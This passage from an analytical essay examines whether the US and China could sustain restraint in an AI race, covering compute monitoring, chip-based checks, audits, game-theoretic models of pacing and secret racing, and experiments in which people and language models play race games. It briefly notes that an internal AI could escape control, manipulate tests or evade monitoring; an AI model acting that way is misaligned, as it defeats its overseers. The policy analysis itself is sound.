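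Suppose that any level of skill is equally likely and that neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. Each team then does best by choosing a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both skills are public, the weaker team will give up almost all its safety for a chance to win, and the stronger team can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. The lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

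The average combines very different risks for close and unequal races. If the stronger team learns that its lead is only 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If it learns that its lead is 0.8, the chance is 20 per cent, much lower than if both teams had remained ignorant. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states developing a dangerous military technology. They find that states likewise compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

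These models describe races already under way. If the states might still agree to stop, learning that they are nearly level could help, because neither could count on winning, as in Goldstein and Salib's footrace. But if the agreement later broke down, each would know that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. It would be safer for inspectors to report whether a state had kept to the rules and reveal as little as possible about its progress.

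The evaluator METR had to work in a similar way when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

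Readers who trust METR can still learn a good deal from such an assessment. The Chinese government would have less reason to trust it, because that would mean accepting an American organisation's judgement of an American company without seeing the evidence. Inspectors chosen by both governments might be more credible, but each government would worry about what information the other's inspectors took home. The inspectors might also disagree, because much of the evidence that METR saw had more than one plausible interpretation.

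Some agreements would require states to reveal how capable their AI is. Wagman proposes that states agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the AI research that AI does by itself or in its ability to manipulate tests, and slow down when those signs appear. Someone would have to measure each side's capabilities to apply such a rule. An inspectorate could limit the harm from disclosure by reporting only whether a state had crossed the agreed threshold.

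### What monitors could use

Satellites can already find large data centres, and estimates of electricity use can help show how many chips they hold. A government can use both methods without permission, and its rival probably expects it to, so such monitoring involves little trade-off with security. However, it shows a state's computing capacity but very little about how the state is using it.

Checks built into chips might supply some of what is missing. A chip could keep a tamper-resistant record of how much computing it had done, and perhaps of whether it had taken part in a large training run, without revealing the model. Katzke and Futerman include such checks among the methods that could support an agreement. But the checks would cover only chips that had them built in, and China would have to trust hardware designed by American companies or persuade the United States to trust Chinese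 hardware. Until both sides can test such a system against people trying to defeat it, they cannot know how many breaches it would miss.

Dean and Larsen propose that a company log all its computing, classify each job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. The company would also describe about 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of the computing classed this way was really going to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including some of it. If the share was only 2 per cent, the chance would be 45 per cent. The auditor would still have to recognise a disguised project from its description, and the sample would not cover any computers the company had left out of its records.

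Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's computing, the method could distinguish their example of pacing, at 20 per cent, from their example of racing, at 66 per cent. It would be much less reassuring under a complete ban, because in a company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, 6 per cent is 60,000 chips, which could carry out 10²⁶ operations in under six weeks at half their maximum speed.

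Companies have begun to release some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures for how the company divides its computing, how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Such audits are therefore possible where a company cooperates. Wagman points out that evaluators inside companies do not solve the problem between rival states, which need to know that no other laboratory is working in secret.

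The best way to find a secret project may be through the people who know about it. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years, and outsiders learned of it after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Suppose each person who knows about a secret AI project has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it each year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it within a year is 92 per cent if 500 people know, but only 22 per cent if 50 do. A government could lower these chances by punishing informers severely, and other countries could raise them by offering informers protection and asylum.

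Governments can combine these methods so that one catches what another misses. If three methods each miss half of all breaches, and their failures are independent, all three will miss only 12.5 per cent. But if each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an innocent state, the chance that at least one does so is 14 per cent. The methods may also fail together. A small project using undeclared computers could escape satellites, chip checks and auditors, so that only the people who worked on it could reveal it.

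### When strong models need less computing

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 make such a project look easier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods.

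About 6,300 H100 chips running at half speed for a year could carry out 10²⁶ operations. At 2025 prices, they would cost around $200 million. A government could easily afford that, and the data centre would be small compared with those of the leading companies. But besides the final training run, researchers need computing to test ideas and train earlier versions, and a state starting without the best methods would need more of it. A limit on all the computing used for AI research would therefore be harder to evade than a limit on a single training run.

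Anthropic has changed its view of where a legal threshold should be, and since June it has proposed 10²⁵ operations. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. He also said that computing remains an important basis for AI research, but that regulators should consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

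The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold. How long that margin would last depends on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly reduction in the computing needed for a given ability, while Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the reduction at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16-fold to 60-fold for models catching up to a level others have already reached.

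| Yearly reduction in the computing needed | Time for a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to need only 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The highest rates probably overstate the danger under a treaty. Developers who are catching up may learn from more advanced models, and a ban on research would slow progress if states obeyed it. But the people most likely to keep improving algorithms would be those already cheating.

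backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. It singles out a proposal called Plan A, under which developers would publish improved algorithms on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. One reply points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models and not necessarily the strongest. If one of those needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and newer methods had since made training three times as efficient, copying it would still take 10²⁶. Another reply concludes that covert projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Both can be right, since a limit on computing may still delay the most capable models even if the delay is shorter than its designers hoped.

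An agreement could instead limit a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create new safety risks.

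Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do with measures of how well they could escape monitoring and how much they help build their successors. To check these measures, independent evaluators would need access to the company's internal work. The measures track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but they would require rival states to show each other much more of what they most want to hide.

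If they refused, inspectors would have to rely on weaker signs and would miss more breaches. Suppose the share they missed in the first example rose from 20 to 60 per cent because a secret project needed fewer chips. A clean inspection would then raise American confidence from 60 per cent to only 69, still just enough for a state that needed 67 per cent. A state that needed 90 per cent would have to be 86 per cent sure of its rival before the inspection.

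## Whether restraint can last when the race is long and progress is partly hidden

An inspection that finds no violations can reassure a government about the past few months, but an agreement to hold back would have to last for years. Each government would repeatedly choose between restraint and racing, knowing at least part of what the other had done so far. Such repetition usually makes cooperation easier, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

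### Why repetition usually helps

Take the prisoner's dilemma in which T is 12, R is 10, P is 1 and S is 0. Suppose both states hold back until one of them races, after which both race for good, a policy that game theorists call a grim trigger. A state that breaks the agreement gains 2 in that round, because it gets 12 instead of 10, and loses 9 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 10. If w is the chance that each round is followed by another, the average number of later rounds is w / (1 − w). Breaking the agreement therefore doesn't pay if

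9 × w / (1 − w) > 2,

which is true when w is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

Constant racing is still an equilibrium, because a state gains nothing by holding back against a rival that always races. The table compares the two policies over the whole game when w is 50 per cent.

| | B holds back until A races | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back until B races | 20, 20 | 1, 13 |
| A always races | 13, 1 | 2, 2 |

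Repetition turns the game into a trust dilemma with a required confidence of 1/8, although the payoffs in each round have not changed. The main obstacle to restraint is now distrust of the other state, rather than the temptation to race while it holds back.

The threat of retaliation can sustain restraint only if the states don't know which round will be the last. In a known last round, neither state has future cooperation to lose, so both race. Because nothing they do in the round before can change that, both race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI adds a further difficulty because its arrival ends the game. A state that reaches AGI in the round in which it cheats has already won by the time its rival starts to retaliate.

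### RAND's repeated game

Abraham and colleagues therefore extend their one-round model, in which racing raises a country's chance of being first but imposes a shared cost, c. The new version has many possible rounds. In each one, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the game continues. Meanwhile, both countries earn money from weaker AI. A country earns C per round if both hold back and F if it races alone.

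In the simpler form of the model, each country chooses one policy and keeps to it until AGI arrives, whatever the other does. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F,

where A and B are the values of first and second place, and x is the chance that a country holding back alone comes first. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with A at 10, B at 2, x at one quarter and c at 1, the large bracket equals 1. Restraint then has to earn a country more from weaker AI than racing alone would, and the table shows how much more.

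| Chance that AGI arrives in a round (1 − p) | Average rounds until AGI | C − F must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 3 |

Restraint is hardest to maintain when AGI is close, because few rounds remain in which states can benefit from restraint. It may be hard to maintain earlier too, since the country with the better AI will usually earn more from it, which would make F larger than C. C could be larger instead if accidents drove customers away from a developer that hurried.

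If the danger is large enough to create a trust dilemma, nearness has the opposite effect. With c at 3, the bracket equals −1, so restraint can survive even if racing alone earns somewhat more from weaker AI. If it earns 0.5 more per round, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if the chance of AGI in each round is above one third. While AGI is far away, the profit from weaker AI tempts each country to race, but as AGI approaches, fear of the shared cost outweighs that profit. Whether time is running out for an agreement therefore depends on how the danger compares with the prize, which is also what separates the two games in a single round.

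### What retaliation adds

Countries that never react to each other are unrealistic, and Abraham and colleagues also consider a grim trigger. If both countries earn the same from weaker AI whatever they do, the condition for restraint becomes

c > (1 − p) × (0.5 − x) × (A − B).

A country that cheats improves its odds of winning for only one round, because its rival then races too. But it bears all of c, since one of the two will now reach AGI by racing. With c at 1 and a gain from racing of 2, restraint can last as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below 50 per cent, and it no longer has to earn more than racing in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues show that if p is close to 1, restraint can last whenever both countries earn more from weaker AI by both holding back than by both racing.

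All of this assumes that the other country notices a breach after one round. If noticing takes n rounds, the cheat has better odds throughout that time, and the condition becomes

c > (1 − pⁿ) × (0.5 − x) × (A − B).

The chance that AGI arrives before the rival notices is 1 − pⁿ. With the same numbers, restraint can last only if that chance is below one half. If each round is a month, the longest delay that restraint can survive is as follows.

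| Monthly chance of AGI | Longest delay before the rival notices |
|---|---|
| 1% | 68 months |
| 3% | 22 months |
| 10% | 6 months |
| 30% | 1 month |

An inspection system that is good enough while AGI is decades away could be useless when AGI is close, even if it works as well as before. If c were above 2, delay would not matter in this way, because a country sure of its rival's restraint would not want to cheat even in complete secrecy.

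### When both sides can see the end coming

Abraham and colleagues keep p, the chance of AGI, fixed, though they acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge builds up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a single decision, so it also leaves out this possible rise. It lists a game in which ASI becomes more likely over time as a possible extension, which could change whether a moratorium is rational.

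A rising chance of AGI can undermine restraint more than the table suggests. Suppose c is 1, the gain from racing is 2, and both governments know that on a certain date the chance of AGI will jump from 10 to 60 per cent per round. After that date, cheating brings an average gain of 1.2, which is more than c, so both will race. In the round before the date, neither can prevent the coming race by holding back, so both race then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both race from the start, as they would in a game with a known last round.

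Uncertainty about when the jump will come can make the agreement hold. If the jump has a 5 per cent chance of coming after each round, a state that keeps to the agreement has about a 31 per cent chance of ending up in a race anyway. It can therefore expect to lose about 0.31 of the payoff from lasting restraint, compared with 0.8 if it cheats at once, so keeping to the agreement is the better choice. Forecasts that agree on when AGI will arrive could weaken this kind of agreement, unless they also lead both governments to believe that the danger exceeds the gain.

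Another group of models, using a different method, reaches a similar result about time. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the winner of a race gets 10,000, and each round of ordinary progress is worth 4. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and outweighs everything else. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 per round, and developers focus on their gains in each round. Santos, Lenaerts and colleagues found in *To regulate or not* (2019) that developers who ignore safety altogether are bound to win a short race, which harms society. In a long race, some conditions call for encouraging developers to take more risk. A rule that suits one stage of AI development may therefore be wrong for another.

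### Pacing AI to match safety research

In RAND's repeated game, a country can choose between only two speeds, and progress in safety doesn't affect the danger. Fudenberg and Koh drop both restrictions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Their two companies can choose any speed up to a maximum, and safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

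To see how the model works, measure time in years and suppose that

- a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 60 per cent a year (α = 0.6);
- its rival's progress at full speed lowers them at 40 per cent a year (β = 0.4);
- safety research moves at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5);
- the companies discount future profits at 30 per cent a year (r = 0.3);
- disaster strikes at a constant rate of 20 per cent a year whenever AI is ahead of safety (λ = 0.2).

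If both companies start level with safety research and keep pace with it, each gets

1 / (r − g × (α − β)) = 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5,

or five times its current annual profit. If both race for ever, each gets

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.3 − 0.2 + 0.2) = 3.3.

Both would rather keep pace with safety. Whether they do so depends on which of the model's three ranges of risk they are in.

Pacing cannot last below the lower limit of the middle range, which is (1 − g) × (α − β), here 10 per cent a year. This is how much faster each company's profits grow when both race instead of pacing. Constant racing is no longer an equilibrium above the upper limit, which is (1 − g) × α, here 30 per cent a year. This is how much growth a company loses by slowing down alone. It is larger than the lower limit because the rival's progress continues to reduce the company's profits. The companies in the example are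 in the middle range, so each will pace only if it expects the other to.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader lets the follower catch up, and then the two slow down together. The leader may race a little further before it starts waiting, and if safety research is too far behind, it does better to race forever.

Even two companies that are level with each other can race for so long that pausing is no longer worthwhile. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that has got ahead of safety research remains dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. With the numbers above, pausing is worth more than racing on only if that takes less than about 1.6 years. Two companies that began level with safety research would be that far ahead of it after racing for 1.6 years. After that, both would do better to keep racing, even though both preferred to pace at the start.

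Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety research moved at three quarters of the maximum speed instead of half, the two limits would fall to 5 and 15 per cent, and constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a disaster rate of 20 per cent. Patience also helps if the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, because a patient company gives more weight to the higher risks later in the race. If the danger is constant, as in the example, patience does not change the limits.

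Fudenberg and Koh prove that for some values in the middle range, including those above, both companies could earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. An understanding between rivals can therefore last and still leave everyone else exposed to danger.

### Progress hidden until release

A company can have a much stronger model internally than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag before deployment, during which new capabilities are invisible to the rival and bring neither profit nor danger. A company can use the lag to race in secret and, before its rival responds, build a lead that it can keep.

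Pacing can survive a short lag. With the numbers above, a company that cheats with a lag of L years gets

10 − 6.67 × e^(−0.1 × L),

where e is about 2.718. With no lag this equals 3.3, the value of an open race. It reaches 5, the value of pacing, when L is about 2.9 years. The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on how dangerous racing is.

| Disaster rate per year | Value of racing for ever | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
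|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | Pacing fails even without a lag |
| 12% | 4.5 | 6 months |
| 15% | 4.0 | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 3.3 | 2.9 years |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5.5 years |
| 30% or more | 2.5 or less | Any lag |

Secrecy does most harm when racing is only slightly worse than pacing. At a disaster rate of 12 per cent, mutual pacing could not last if rivals saw each other's progress a year late, but it could if the lag were three months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow its internal research. This disclosure is in the company's own interest if it leads a rival to hold back. But it doesn't guarantee pacing, because mutual racing is an equilibrium whatever the lag.

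The model probably understates the harm from secrecy, because an internal AI system can do damage before its release. It could escape control or speed up the research that produces its successor. During the lag, the company would be taking risks that its rival could neither see nor respond to.

### From companies to states

In one respect, restraint is easier for states than for the companies in this model, because governments have more reason to count the harm a disaster would do to society. The companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted that harm.

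Most of the other differences make restraint harder. A company has to deploy a model to earn money from it, so rivals eventually learn about its secret work. A state could keep a military system secret until it used it. The lag before rivals found out would then last as long as the project, unless inspectors, spies or defectors shortened it.

The model also assumes that the race never ends. In the example, a company that raced in secret for two years would gain a lead equal to one year's work at full speed, and its rival could retaliate by racing for as long as both survived. But if ASI brought a decisive military advantage, a state that built it in secret would face no retaliation. The table of lags is therefore too optimistic for states that expect such an advantage. The condition from the repeated RAND game is a better guide for them, because it depends on the chance that a cheat wins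 before its rival notices.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both companies have the same level of safety. Two states would have the same level only if they shared their safety research. If one state kept its research secret, it might reasonably believe it could safely go faster, while its rival would see only that it was speeding up. Sharing the research would remove that cause of suspicion, as long as it didn't also reveal how to build stronger systems.

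The middle range does carry over, and it is a trust dilemma with a time limit. Governments in that range need to reach an understanding before AI gets too far ahead of safety.

### Who stops first

In *Racing to Ruin*, their other paper of 2026, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes from developing AI, so the danger ends once both companies stop. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, both always stop by a definite point. Rivalry can still make them stop later. In one example, they stop after 1.0 unit of time if they share the market equally regardless of who leads, and after 1.9 to 3.5 units if the leader gets a larger share.

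If news of a stop arrives late, the company that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which racing brings disaster after one year on average, if their unit of time is taken to be a year. If its rival would also stop on noticing, a company does better to stop first than to race for ever, as long as the rival takes less than 15 years on average to notice. At 15 years, the rival has only about a 6 per cent chance of noticing before disaster strikes. Even that small chance is worth taking, because a joint stop is worth 8.5 times as much as a race to the end.

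Doubt about whether the rival is willing to stop does more harm than delayed news. Suppose each company thinks the other may never stop. If news takes two years on average, the companies can agree to stop on the same day only if each is at least 9 per cent confident that the other is willing to stop. To stop first without such an agreement, a company must be at least 17 per cent confident. Below 9 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both companies are willing to stop. These percentages are low because racing in the example is almost hopeless. A government that thought it could probably survive a race would need much more confidence in its rival before stopping.

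Faster news about a rival can make restraint harder. When a company can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to keep racing until it has that confirmation, and if both do this, neither stops. If each company in the example is 8 per cent confident in the other, they can stop together when news takes more than 28 months on average. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because the rival will soon follow. This problem is a narrow exception to the general case for monitoring, since it arises only when confidence is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Two governments could also reduce it by stopping in small, matched steps, so that neither has to go far before the other follows.

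Permanent stopping is a strong assumption for states. Dismantling chip factories would be close to permanent, but switching off data centres would not. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if stopping were reversible, the threat of starting again could enforce an early stop, but it could also keep a race going past the point where both sides would otherwise have stopped.

They also consider a danger that remains after everyone has stopped. Companies that already live with a high risk of disaster have less of a future to protect, so a higher but constant risk prolongs the race. The prospect of a growing risk restrains them. A warning that AI is already extremely dangerous could therefore prolong the race, unless it came with evidence that stopping would make people safer.

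### A laggard that will not wait

States can also compete over when to use a technology they only partly understand. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states whose knowledge grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough can use the technology safely, unless its rival wins first.

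They score victory at 0, disaster at −1 and defeat at −e, where e measures enmity and lies between 0 and 1. Consider a laggard that is sure to lose if it waits. If it acts now, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Acting is better if

0.5 × e > 0.1,

that is, if defeat is more than a fifth as bad as disaster. If its chance of winning were only 5 per cent, it would act only if defeat were more than two thirds as bad.

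The most dangerous rival is therefore a hostile laggard with a real chance of winning. If such a state catches up, the risk of disaster can fall, because it can then hope to win without cutting corners on safety. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it waits, and the risk rises when it catches up and begins to compete. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a close race is the most dangerous, because neither team can wait for a safer version and each can gain on an equal rival only by giving up safety.

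A US policy of holding China back could therefore make restraint either easier or harder. Stafford and colleagues warn against trying to adjust the gap between rivals based on their model, and think reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, greater enmity never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it.

Their other main result is that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states avoid the most powerful version when using it carries more than a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If researchers reduce that risk to just under 17 per cent, both states use it at every stage, and the overall danger rises. Only reducing the risk further clearly makes the world safer.

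This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety research favours pacing, because the two concern different kinds of progress. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, raising the speed of safety research from half to three quarters of the maximum increases the amount of AI that companies can develop without any danger, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium. Lowering the disaster rate from 20 to 8 per cent a year makes racing less dangerous but still unsafe. The companies then race, and since they never stop, disaster eventually becomes certain. Safety work that makes a reckless project somewhat less likely to fail could therefore weaken an agreement, while work on safe alternatives would strengthen it.

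*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a deal that gives a laggard a continuing reason to wait. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. No outside authority has to enforce the pact, because a laggard that cheated would lose future discoveries. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. As with other rewards in a repeated game, the laggard values future discoveries less when it expects the race to end soon, so the leader would have to offer more as AGI came closer.

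## What people and AI models do in experimental races and war games

Formal models describe what states would do if they calculated correctly and expected their rivals to do the same. Experiments can show how people behave when facing such choices. The simplest are laboratory stag hunts, in which researchers set the payoffs and so know that the players are in a trust dilemma.

### Stag hunts in the laboratory

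In an experiment that Russell Cooper and three colleagues published in 1992, players chose either to play safe or to cooperate, the equivalent of restraint. Playing safe earned 800 points whatever the other player did. Cooperating earned 1,000 if both players did it and nothing if only one did, so a player had to be at least 80 per cent confident that the other would cooperate for it to be worth the risk. Once the players had some experience, nearly every pair played safe. When both players could first announce what they meant to do, about nine pairs in ten cooperated, although the announcements weren't binding. When only one player could make an announcement, about half of the pairs cooperated.

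Governments should expect less from talk than the players in this experiment could. A player who intended to play safe earned 800 whatever the other player did, and so had no reason to mislead them. In the AI trust dilemma with T = 2 and P = 1, a state that intends to race does better if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint and then race.

Cooperation is also harder in larger groups. In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people each pick a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more when the group's lowest number was higher, but picking a higher number cost more. Each player earned $1.30 a round if all picked 7 and $0.70 if all picked 1. Someone who picked 7 when another player picked 1 earned $0.10. About a third of the players picked 7 in the first round, but by the tenth about seven in ten were picking 1. When people played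 the same game with one fixed partner, most pairs settled on 7. An agreement between the United States and China is more like the two-player game, while a halt that any single developer could ruin is more like the group game.

### A race for a small prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played rival technology companies. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development (restraint), which took them one step forward, and unsafe development (racing), which took them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

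Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. The winner, or each of the tied players, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had raced, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

In each round, players also earned 2.4 points for racing alone, 2 if both raced, 1 if both held back and 0.6 for holding back alone. A single round is therefore a deadlock, but the prize and the setback can change that over a whole race. If each player either always races or always holds back for nine rounds, mutual restraint is worth 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 to each player, and holding back alone is worth 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Before allowing for the setback, racing alone is worth 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 and mutual racing 50 + 9 × 2 = 68.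 The table includes the setback, and its last column gives the share of choices after the first round in which people raced.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Required confidence | People raced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | No level is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Trust dilemma | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Trust dilemma | 3% | 56% |

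The race would be a prisoner's dilemma if the maximum risk were between 13 and 52 per cent, but no group played at a risk in that range.

People responded to the risk much less than these payoffs would suggest. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would race less when the risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They found practically no difference, although the higher risk cuts the required confidence from 68 per cent to 3. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing the early results. People in that group raced more, but only by about 8 percentage points, which was barely statistically significant.

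One reason may be that players could mix racing with holding back. Against a rival who always held back, a player could win by half a step by racing once and holding back for the other eight rounds. Even in the group with the highest risk, this carried only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and was worth about 99 on average, compared with 59 for mutual restraint. Players therefore had a strong temptation to race a little, even where racing every round was not worthwhile. A real AI race would offer the same temptation if a tiny lead were enough to take the whole prize.

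The setback also struck only players who won or tied, so the experiment did not test a shared catastrophe. Finishing behind protected a player, but it would not protect a country whose rival built a dangerous ASI first. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival always races, a player who holds back in the first round and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind, escapes the setback and earns 16.6. A player who races from the start can expect only 6.8. If the winner's setback had wiped out both players' earnings, the player who finished half a step behind could have expected only 1.7.

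### Copying a rival and falling behind

People's choices depended more on their rival's last move. The odds that a player would race were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just raced, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. People who raced in the first round were also somewhat more likely to race later. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main prediction had failed. They also used the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more inclined to race than others. The estimated effect of the rival's last move was then less than half as large and no longer clearly different from zero.

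Copying does not show which game the players think they are in. It is expected in a trust dilemma, where each side matches what it expects the other to do, but Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people often copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas too.

The evidence that falling behind makes people race, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had held back, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of racing by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out the players' first choices. After a round in which only one player had raced, that player was estimated to be slightly more likely to race again when ahead. The experiment therefore only weakly supports models in which the player who is behind is the reckless one.

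The players were individuals competing for £2. Their average age was 28, and 44 per cent were from South Africa. Governments have far more at stake and can pay analysts to work out the payoffs, so they might respond more to a change in the danger. They would also know less about their rivals than the players did, who saw each other's moves and progress after every round. Even with that information, the players raced in more than half of their choices, so seeing what a rival does may not be enough to produce restraint.

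### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same race with language models, each playing a copy of itself. People had raced in 56 per cent of their choices in the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano raced in 17 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano raced in 54 per cent, close to the human rate, and three Google Gemini models raced in 73 to 83 per cent.

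Claude Opus 5 raced in almost every decision when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. Its choices followed the payoffs in the table more closely than people's did. GPT-5-nano rarely raced, and did so about as often at each of the three levels of risk.

A model can race about as often as people do and still behave differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict each choice from the risk, the round, the gap between the players and both players' last moves. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of what the program relied on when predicting people's choices, but 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, which raced almost as often as people did. Claude Sonnet 5 was the closest to people on this measure, at 51 per cent, but it raced less than half as often as they did. People also differed from one another far more than copies of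 any one model did.

Adding players did not consistently make the models race more or less. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano raced in 16, 27 and 22 per cent of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 per cent. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures do not show the effect of group size alone.

A model's choices depended heavily on how the researchers described its role. Models raced between 50 and 98 percentage points more often when told that their company's executive was very willing to take risks than when told that the executive was very cautious. People's willingness to gamble, which was tested before the race, had practically no relation to how often they raced. Anyone who uses models to simulate Washington and Beijing might therefore get back the attitudes they wrote into the instructions.

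A model may also make plausible choices without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly identified the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time, and its success rate was 22 per cent for updating that state after a move and 17 per cent for calculating expected payoffs. The researchers gave this test to only one model, and larger ones may do much better. Still, the result is a good reason to check that a model can follow a game before treating its choices as strategy.

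### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts told as stories

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two main games directly in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a list of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and deploying the weapons quickly, while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy.

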